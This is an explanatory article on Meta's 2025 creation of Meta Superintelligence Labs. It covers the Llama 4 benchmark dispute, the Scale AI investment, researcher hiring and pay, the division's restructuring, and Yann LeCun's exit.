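# Meta Superintelligence Labs: the 2025 reorganisation, its aims, and what Meta's data and reach are worth in the business market

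## What was Meta's position in AI before June 2025, and why did it start again?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence (AI) division of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025. He put the company's AI research, model training and products into one organisation, hired outsiders to run it, and set out to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

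By June 2025, Meta had run an AI research laboratory for more than eleven years and had given away a successful family of language models, and its chat assistant had almost a billion monthly users. It started again mostly because its newest models disappointed the people who tried them that spring and, by all accounts, disappointed Zuckerberg too.

### How labs make language models, and how Meta makes money

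OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs, meaning they train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current level. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write a program or answer a medical question without separate training for each job. Few organisations can afford to build one at this level. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

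A language model is a network of simple computing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights a little whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge, but its answers are often unhelpful. In the second stage, post-training, developers make the answers more helpful by training the model on examples of good ones, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, and setting it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. In 2025 a growing share of the industry's progress came from post-training and from "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate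 steps before they answer.

A lab can publish a finished model's weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. Such a model has open weights. Or the lab can keep the weights and sell access, either in its own app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies use the model in their software and pay by the amount used. A lab that publishes its best weights gives up much of the income from selling access, because customers can run the model themselves or buy access from the cheapest hosting company.

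Meta could accept that because it makes its money from advertising. Its apps are free, and businesses pay to advertise to the people who use them. Meta (2025), in its results for 2024, reported revenue of $164.5 billion, of which $160.6 billion, about 98%, came from advertising. Other revenue from its social apps was $1.7 billion. After spending $43.9 billion on research and development, the company still made an operating profit of $69.4 billion. Advertising's share of revenue has barely changed since. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026).

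### FAIR, GenAI and the Llama models

Meta, then called Facebook, opened Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks. FAIR worked much like a university department and gave away a lot of what it made. Its best-known product is probably PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and training neural networks. FAIR released it in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT. LeCun stopped running the lab in 2018 but stayed on as chief scientist. When the company became Meta in 2021, the F in FAIR came to stand for "Fundamental".

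Meta did not design FAIR to win a product race. Goldman (2025) points out in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun has long doubted that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for writing scientific text, and withdrew it after three days because it produced racist and false material. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the same month. According to Goldman, Zuckerberg then rebuilt the whole company around generative AI.

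FAIR developed the first Llama model, which was released in February 2023. A separate product group, GenAI, then took over the family, and LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with it after the first release. Llama 2 followed later in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. Goldman called these models highly successful and credited them with helping Meta recover from its underwhelming bet on the metaverse, the virtual-reality project it had renamed itself after.

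In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg gave two reasons for giving Llama away. He argued that Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue as it would for OpenAI. He also argued that if outside developers built on Llama and improved it, Meta would never have to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. The first argument is consistent with Meta's accounts. The second holds only while Llama is good enough for developers to choose it, and by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered them a strong alternative with its own open-weight models.

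Zuckerberg's statements differ on how close Llama came to the frontier. In the 2024 letter, he presented Llama 3.1 as the first open model at frontier level. In Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), he called Muse Wonder, a product of the new division, "our first frontier model". The statements can both be true on a generous reading, but the second suggests that Meta's earlier models, including Llama 3.1, had not reached the frontier.

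On a call with investors in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that a personalised AI assistant would reach more than a billion people that year, and that this assistant would be Meta AI, which is built into Meta's apps (Fortune, 2025). Meta planned to power it with Llama 4.

### Llama 4 and the disputed ranking

On 4 April, before Llama 4 launched, the news site The Information reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed the model because it did worse than expected on technical benchmarks, and that the company worried about falling behind OpenAI on some features. The report, summarised in MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025), also mentioned a planned API that would let businesses build Llama into their software.

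Meta released the models the next day, Saturday. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models for download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three used a design called mixture of experts, new to the Llama family. An ordinary model uses all its weights to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). In Maverick, parts of the network have 128 parallel blocks, called "experts", plus one shared block, and each token passes through the shared block and only one expert. Maverick therefore has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

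| Model | Weights used per token | Total weights | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | released for download |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | released for download |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | still in training |

Hosted versions of the new models cost less than DeepSeek's and up to ten times less than OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the news site The Decoder. Their quality was harder to establish. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, the equivalent of dozens of long books, but it had trained the model on passages of at most 256,000 tokens and relied on the ability to carry over to longer ones. The Decoder reported that the Llama 4 models struggled with long texts in independent tests. Meta's comparisons were also selective. It measured Maverick against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and claimed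 the state of the art for Behemoth only among "non-reasoning models", when several competitors were already selling reasoning models.

Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena turned a lukewarm reception into a scandal. On this public ranking, also called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into ratings much like those used in chess, which account for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Maverick's score put it in second place.

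Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. Testers soon noticed that the two behaved differently. On 8 April LMArena's organisers responded in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the contests, tightened their rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking. It ranked around 32nd, below older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

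Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one happened to be optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not told voters that the score belonged to a different model from the one on offer. The label was accurate, but most people who saw the score would probably still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

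Later that month, a wider study made the episode look less like a one-off. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million LMArena contests and found that the organisers had let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even when no version is tuned for the leaderboard, because every rating includes some random error. If all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would still have been, on average, about two standard errors above the true value.

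Singh and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from private testing, so Meta was the extreme case of a practice that LMArena allowed. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that began the investigation after it felt that LMArena had under-sampled its models. They disclosed this, and it does not affect the study's calculations.

As he was leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported the interview in January 2026. LeCun had not worked on Llama 4 and was starting a company on the premise that language models are a dead end, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but he was admitting something that reflected badly on his own employer.

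### Behemoth, and what Zuckerberg concluded

Behemoth might have improved Meta's position. In April, Meta called it one of the world's smartest language models and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta had already used Behemoth to help train Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's outputs.

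But Meta kept delaying the release. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to launch Behemoth at its developer conference in April, had moved the launch to June, and now expected "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. People at Meta also worried that it would not live up to the company's public claims about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025). By the end of autumn, Meta had still not released it.

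The Journal's sources said that senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, also reported this, but noted that OpenAI and others had found their largest models improving less than hoped. So part of Behemoth's trouble may have been that Meta put its biggest effort into model size just as larger models were bringing smaller gains. A better team might have made the same choice, though perhaps it would have noticed the smaller gains sooner.

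Meta had been losing people as well. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, left that spring. Goldman listed others who had left in the previous year or so, including Boris Cherny, an engineer who moved to Anthropic and created its programming tool Claude Code, and three researchers who founded an AI agent start-up.

None of this had hurt the business. In the first quarter of 2025 revenue grew by 16%, to $42.3 billion, and in the same results Meta (2025) reported "almost 1 billion monthly actives" for Meta AI. Capital expenditure, mainly on data centres and computers, was heading for about $72 billion that year. Even with these users and resources, Meta still did not have a model that developers preferred.

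Zuckerberg seems to have blamed his AI staff and the way he had organised them. Bloomberg reported in June that he was dissatisfied with Llama 4, that Meta staff had criticised it as overambitious and underperforming, and that these setbacks had led him to become much more directly involved in AI. According to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*, which summarised the story, he planned a new group of about 50 people and had their desks moved close to his. LeCun later gave a similar but harsher account, saying that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the entire GenAI organisation.

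All of this comes from unnamed sources and one departing scientist, and there were other explanations for the failure. LeCun said FAIR had produced plenty of new ideas but the product teams had ignored them in favour of what was safe and proven, which would argue for giving the researchers more say. Instead, in June Zuckerberg agreed to invest more than $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to run the new division, with LeCun reporting to him.

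## How did Meta recruit the leaders and researchers of the new lab?

Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016 to supply labelled data, at first mainly to companies developing self-driving cars. Its contractors around the world marked up images and, once chatbots became a business, helped refine and test language models. Scale had never trained a leading language model, but by 2025 its customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so Zuckerberg was investing in a supplier of the companies he wanted to catch up with.

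Mark Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting personally. According to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, he went through AI research papers, listed the most-cited authors and interviewed candidates. He also tried to buy whole start-ups. When that failed, or when a purchase would have meant a long merger review, he hired the people he wanted instead.

### How the Scale AI deal worked

On 12 June 2025, Meta and Scale announced that Meta would buy 49% of Scale in non-voting shares. Most accounts put the price at $14.3 billion, though Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded it up and reported that Meta paid in cash. That price implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, roughly twice its previous valuation of $14 billion.

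Scale's investors and employees shared the proceeds. The investment firm Tiger Global had put in $200 million, and its stake was worth more than $1 billion after the deal, according to the Financial Times' *Meta beefs up disappointing AI division with $15 billion Scale AI investment* (2025). Wang moved to Meta with a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees, and Jason Droege, Scale's strategy chief, became its interim chief executive. Meta also agreed to buy more data from Scale.

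Meta therefore got a leader for its new lab, closer ties to a data supplier and almost half of any future profits at Scale, but not control of the company. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, but Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised customers in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that he would have no part in daily operations and would recuse himself where interests conflicted. They also promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information.

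Meta paid a lot for its stake in Scale, a company that did most of its business in data labelling. According to VectorShift's (2025) summary of Meta's earnings call, Meta spent $15.1 billion in the quarter on stakes in private companies, including Scale. That was close to the $17.01 billion that Meta (2025) reported as capital expenditure for the same three months.

Scale's growth could have justified the price. It had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, so its valuation had risen no faster than its expected sales. But most of that $2 billion was to come from labelling data for OpenAI and other AI developers, several of which competed with Meta. Semafor saw the purchase as a bet that labs would keep needing data made by people and could not rely on text generated by other models. Even if so, Meta could have bought the data as an ordinary customer. The extra money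 makes most sense as the price of hiring Wang.

### Why the deal needed no merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large acquisition in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice in advance. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the duty depends on what the buyer acquires: voting securities, assets, or interests in businesses that are not corporations. Hiring a chief executive is not an acquisition, and according to an inquiry letter published by the FTC, shares that give no right to elect directors are not voting securities.

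Advocacy groups objected to the deal that August in a letter, Public Knowledge's *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction* (2025). They called it a vertical merger in all but name, meaning a merger between a company and its supplier. They also argued that Meta had deliberately kept its stake just under a 50% threshold for mandatory reporting. This looks mistaken, because the deal fell outside the rules on account of Meta's stake carrying no votes. Their worry that a supplier of Meta's competitors would come under Meta's influence does not depend on the threshold.

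Regulators could still challenge the deal. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) noted that the Clayton Act lets them investigate deals that don't give the buyer control, and lets them act when the same person helps to direct competing companies. They had rarely used the power against minority stakes. In Reuters' *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025), David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, said that taking non-voting shares gave Meta "a lot of protection".

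Other companies had already tested how regulators would respond to what lawyers call "reverse acqui-hires", in which the buyer hires a start-up's people and usually licenses its technology without acquiring the company. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license the start-up Inflection's models and hire most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.AI. The FTC opened inquiries into the Microsoft and Amazon deals but had taken no enforcement action over either by June 2025. Meta's version differed in that it bought shares and left most of the staff at the start-up.

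Regulators have since taken more interest in such deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency was examining whether companies had structured them to avoid having to notify regulators, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal named the Scale deal in a letter urging the agencies to act. But as of mid-2026 Goodwin knew of no US enforcement action against such a deal, and took this as a sign that the agencies might struggle to win a case without evidence of deliberate evasion.

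### What happened to Scale

Scale's competitors expected to benefit. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the data company Turing, told Semafor that some clients might prefer "a more neutral provider". A lab's data orders can show which skills it is trying to teach its models, and few labs would want a company half-owned by Meta to hold that information, even if the contract promised to protect it.

Google, Scale's largest customer, paid the company $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Within days of the deal, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work to them, according to Verdict, which cited Reuters. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back from Scale.

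OpenAI's finance chief first indicated that the company would continue to work with Scale. Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was ending the relationship. The deal may not be the only cause, since Fortune had reported that OpenAI decided months earlier to reduce some of its work with Scale.

In July Scale laid off 200 employees and cut ties with many of its international contractors, saying it had expanded too quickly (Tom's Hardware, *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*). In November its chief financial officer said Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was "not captive to Meta" (Newsio, 2025). He would not discuss particular customers.

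Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, an increase of up to 15% in a year when it had expected to more than double its sales. The total includes whatever Meta paid, so sales to other customers may have fallen.

Droege moved investment away from labelling and towards building AI applications for governments and large companies such as Cisco and Ernst & Young. In July 2026 Scale hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive, which Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interpreted as a sign of the same change. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for leading labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) listed OpenAI and Google among the labs the team served, so the break with them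 may have been less complete than the reports of June 2025 suggested.

Scale has survived, but Meta paid $14.3 billion for a share of a business that the deal damaged. If Meta thinks the price was worth it, that is probably because it hired Wang.

### Friedman, Gross and the companies Meta could not buy

Zuckerberg also wanted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Meta tried and failed to buy the company. It also failed to buy Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg reportedly also approached Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, but did not acquire it.

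These refusals show that money was not enough for Meta to recruit everyone it wanted. Founders who had recently left a large lab to run their own could raise capital elsewhere, and selling to Meta would have meant working for a large company again.

Meta did hire Daniel Gross, who had been running Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 June that he and Nat Friedman were joining Wang's team. Friedman had run GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, and then a leading AI investment firm. Meta reportedly invested billions of dollars in that firm to secure his move. If so, it recruited him much as it had recruited Wang, whose company it had also invested in heavily.

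Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Friedman had advised Meta for a year, was a long-standing investor in Scale, and had co-hosted a security summit with Scale in 2023. Zuckerberg put him in charge of AI products and applied research, as Wang's partner in leading the division. Zuckerberg had thus chosen two leaders who already knew each other and had made their names by building and funding companies, and he relied on other recruits for the science.

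### The eleven researchers

In his memo to staff on 30 June, Zuckerberg named eleven new technical hires. Seven came from OpenAI.

| Name | Came from | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Training models to reason in steps by rewarding good results; co-created the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode and o4-mini; led post-training for models that handle images and sound |
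| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI, earlier Google | Image generation, including GPT-4o's |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Several GPT and o-series models; reasoning for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic, earlier 11 years at Meta | Inference, the running of finished models |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini and reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3 and other models; led a post-training group |
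| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, earlier Google | Speech; technical lead for the voice assistant Maya |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI, earlier Google | o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1; led work on perception |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; led work on synthetic training data |

Zuckerberg was clearly hiring for experience with reasoning models. Meta had not yet released one, and eight of the eleven had worked on one at OpenAI or Google. Several of them had built the same models together, which probably made them more useful to Meta than equally good researchers who had never worked together. They knew how a working system fitted together, including details that labs no longer publish. Zuckerberg wanted the new group to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

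### What Meta offered them

The best-documented offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who was not on this list. He had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington, worked on models that combine images and text at the Allen Institute for AI, and co-founded Vercept, a start-up of about ten people. The New York Times and other outlets reported that summer that he had turned down about $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted about $250 million over four years. Neither side has published a contract, so even this figure comes only from press reports.

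Other figures are less certain. In June 2025 Goldman reported that Meta had offered dozens of researchers packages of seven to nine figures, a range wide enough to cover both a good engineer's normal pay and Deitke's. The best-known figure came from a competitor, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said that Meta was offering many of his researchers "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in pay.

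Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a staff meeting that Altman was "being dishonest" and that the market was hot but "not that hot", according to *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs, Names Who He Poached From OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025).

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. By citing $100 million, Altman could make anyone who left look greedy and an ordinary large offer from Meta look disappointing. Bosworth was talking to employees who had presumably not been offered anything like that much. Their statements are also not exact opposites, because a signing bonus is money for joining, whereas a package such as Deitke's spreads pay over several years and usually depends on staying. Deitke's reported deal shows that Meta would go above $100 million in total for at least one person, but not that it paid anyone that much to sign or made such offers to many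 people. Some later news stories repeated the $100 million bonus without attributing it to Altman.

### Why a researcher might be worth that much

The economic case for hiring better researchers rests on the cost of computers. A lab's researchers decide which experiments to run and how to train the next model, and a bad decision can waste months of computing, as Meta had just seen with Behemoth. If a better researcher gets more out of the same computers, that improvement is worth more when the computers are expensive.

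A rough calculation shows how much better the researchers would have to be. The group of about 50 people that Zuckerberg was reported to be planning provides a convenient size, and Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) put Meta's expected capital expenditure for 2025 at up to $72 billion. Suppose that all 50 were paid as much as Deitke, and that a quarter of the spending went on computers for developing models:

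- Pay for one researcher: $250 million ÷ 4 years = $62.5 million a year.
- Pay for the group: 50 × $62.5 million = about $3.1 billion a year.
- Computers for developing models: $72 billion ÷ 4 = $18 billion a year.
- Pay as a share of computers: $3.1 billion ÷ $18 billion = about 17%.

So the group would earn its pay if it got as much from $18 billion of computers as an unpaid group would get from about $21 billion. The pay assumption is almost certainly too high, since few of the 50 can have had Deitke's terms. The assumption that a quarter of the spending went on developing models is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the share were only a tenth, the required improvement would be 43%.

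A good idea can deliver an improvement of well over 17%. Jack Rae, one of the eleven, had led the work on two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but DeepMind trained it on over four times as much text, and it performed better for about the same amount of computing. A lab can apply an idea like that to every machine it owns, so the gain from one researcher's idea could cover the cost of the other 49.

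The argument's weakness is that it compares hiring expensive researchers with hiring nobody. Meta's real alternative was to hire very good researchers for perhaps a few million dollars a year, so the case for Deitke's pay depends on how much better he is than they are. Nobody can measure that difference well, before or after hiring him. DeepMind also published what it learned from Chinchilla, so other labs benefited without hiring anyone. The argument is stronger for unpublished knowledge about how OpenAI trains its reasoning models, but that knowledge goes out of date, perhaps before a four-year contract ends.

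Hiring someone can also benefit a company by keeping that person from a competitor. WilmerHale reported that FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised this as an industry-wide concern, citing research that found firms may hire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it". There is no good evidence that Meta hired anyone for this reason, but a company in its position would gain something from weakening OpenAI even if the researchers it hired produced little.

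### Resentment, loyalty and OpenAI's response

Spending this way carried risks inside Meta. Goldman noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and that his appointment might be unpopular with Meta's many AI researchers. The pay probably made resentment more likely. People who had spent years on Llama now had to work beside newcomers who might be earning many times as much, under a chief executive who had shown he preferred outsiders.

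People who change jobs for money may do so again. Goldman reported that one venture capitalist had written that he knew of three cases in which Meta made enormous offers and still lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic. By the end of August, Field (2025) was asking in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* whether Zuckerberg could keep the people he had just recruited. Pay spread over four years gives them a reason to stay, but a determined competitor can offer to replace what they would lose by leaving.

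Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the departures as theft and compared them to someone "breaking into our home". The company began adjusting its pay and devising what it called "creative" ways to keep people. This was probably expensive for OpenAI, which had no advertising business like Meta's to pay for it. Even when Meta failed to hire a researcher, its offer could raise the amount OpenAI had to pay to keep that person.

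## How is the division organised, and has the arrangement held?

Wang gave Zuckerberg a plan before joining Meta. In April 2025, soon after the release of Llama 4, Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports the two men's account of this on a podcast in October 2026. Wang's first principle was that Meta did not need many people, provided they were very good. He also thought the company should be willing to start from scratch.

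But Meta already had thousands of people working on AI, and it was much less clear what they would do. Over the summer Zuckerberg and Wang gave two different answers.

### The memo of 30 June 2025

Until then, Meta had three main AI teams, which Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* lists as FAIR, an AI products group under Connor Hayes, and AGI Foundations. Meta had formed AGI Foundations only about a month earlier, in May, from part of the old GenAI group to continue developing Llama.

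In the memo, which Fortune published in full, Zuckerberg put all three teams into MSL and added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang, as chief AI officer, would lead the division with Friedman, who still had to work out the details of his role with Hayes. Meta soon moved Hayes to run Threads. Zuckerberg did not mention LeCun, who now reported to Wang.

Zuckerberg planned for the existing teams to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which would power Meta AI, while the new lab started research "in parallel" on their successors. This was a reasonable precaution, since more than a billion people a month used the assistant and the new lab had nothing to offer them yet. But it also meant asking the Llama team to keep improving models that their better-paid colleagues had come to replace. Zuckerberg said he would invite several existing employees to join the new lab.

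The plan lasted seven weeks.

### The four groups

On 19 August Wang told staff that the division needed to organise around "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, which cites Bloomberg. He dissolved AGI Foundations and divided MSL into four groups.

| Group | Head in August 2025 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Trains Meta's largest models |
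| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun leading long-term research | Does fundamental research and supplies ideas to TBD Lab |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Builds the models into Meta's products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Provides computer clusters, data systems and developers' tools |

TBD stands for "to be determined", a provisional name that the lab has kept. The lab is responsible for every stage of training, and Wang wanted it to explore an "omni model", probably one that handles text, images and sound together.

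A new method would pass through the division roughly as follows. A researcher at FAIR has an idea for getting more out of the training data and tests it on a small model. If it works, TBD Lab may use it in a large training run, on computers that MSL Infra provides. TBD Lab then post-trains the model, and Friedman's group builds it into Meta AI or another product. Friedman's group took in several teams, including those for the assistant, voice and media, because Wang wanted product research closer to product development.

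In principle, this addresses LeCun's complaint that product teams ignored FAIR's ideas. Field quotes Wang as writing that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL" and that TBD Lab would try to use many of its ideas. But TBD Lab chooses which ones to use. Methods that help a small model often do little for a large one, and a failed training run is expensive, so whoever is responsible for the run has good reason to prefer proven methods. Putting FAIR and the training team under the same boss does not change that. Wang also had divided interests, because he ran TBD Lab while supervising other groups that needed computers and staff too.

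The new structure made Wang more powerful. Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, lists Friedman among those reporting to Wang, although Zuckerberg had introduced him as Wang's partner. Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers from OpenAI, had become the division's chief scientist. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, counted Zhao among the group leaders who would report to Wang, but Glover noted that Wang's memo listed every senior figure except Zhao as reporting to Wang.

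Glover also noticed that Wang assigned the members of AGI Foundations to products, infrastructure and FAIR, and did not mention TBD Lab as a destination. So most of the people who had built Llama would probably have no part in training its successor.

Around the same time, Meta froze hiring across the division. It had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by mid-August, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Glover cites. The company called the freeze ordinary budget planning for the next year and made exceptions for critical roles, which Wang's staff reviewed weekly. That explanation is plausible, since Meta had by then hired many of the people it wanted most. But the freeze also blocked transfers within Meta, including to TBD Lab, unless Wang approved them.

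### The first departures

By the end of August, reporters were counting resignations. Meta confirmed to Field that Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab less than a month after joining, but said that two others reporters had counted, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started work there. Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak also left, but from the wider division. Nayak, a director of product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI.

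Meta distinguished between recruits who left the lab and those who never started, a distinction The Decoder dismissed as public-relations hair-splitting. The distinction is fair when counting resignations among working staff, but a researcher who accepts a job and never starts is still a failed recruitment. Even by the press's count, Meta had lost only a few of its new recruits.

Meta also came close to losing a more important researcher, Zhao. The Financial Times reported that he had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork, according to The Decoder. Four people familiar with the matter said Meta responded by making him chief AI scientist. Meta's spokesperson replied that Zhao had co-founded the lab and held a leadership role from the start. These accounts could both be true, in which case Meta chose its top scientist partly to stop him leaving. That is not necessarily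 a bad reason, since Zhao helped create ChatGPT.

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported friction between Wang and Zuckerberg, with Zuckerberg wanting to move faster towards superintelligence than Wang did. Meta denied it.

Relations between the newcomers and Meta's existing researchers were worse, and some of the existing researchers threatened to quit. Pay was probably one reason, but the two groups also disagreed about what to build. The New York Times reported that Wang's team was abandoning Behemoth and considering keeping the weights of its next model private. Many of Meta's researchers had built their reputations by publishing their work and giving it away, so they had a lot to lose if the weights became private.

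### Job cuts and LeCun's exit

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division. On 22 October it reported that the company was cutting about 600 jobs there, roughly one in six, which left just under 3,000 people. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, for which Meta continued to hire.

Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That is a reason to keep TBD Lab small, since a group of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs who might need to talk to each other and a group of 100 contains 4,950. It explains much less about cutting a division of around 3,600, where most people never had to agree with each other. A simpler explanation is that Wang thought the other three groups had more people than the new plan required, and that money and computers were better used on TBD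 Lab.

LeCun announced in November that he was leaving after twelve years. He had already lost much of his influence, though he later denied to the Financial Times that Wang had been giving him orders.

He also left because he had long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors compound. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If every token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay on course about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

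The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they have become much more reliable on long tasks, so this argument looks weaker than when LeCun first made it.

His other argument is harder to test. LeCun says that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He wants systems to learn this mainly from video and other sensory data. They would predict the important features of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Improvements in language models do not show whether this approach would eventually overtake them.

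LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris in December 2025 to pursue his research programme. The company raised $1.03 billion the following March and does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years. Zuckerberg wanted a leading model within about a year. LeCun's programme probably could not have been a priority at MSL on that schedule, even if he and Wang had got on perfectly.

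### The cuts of 2026

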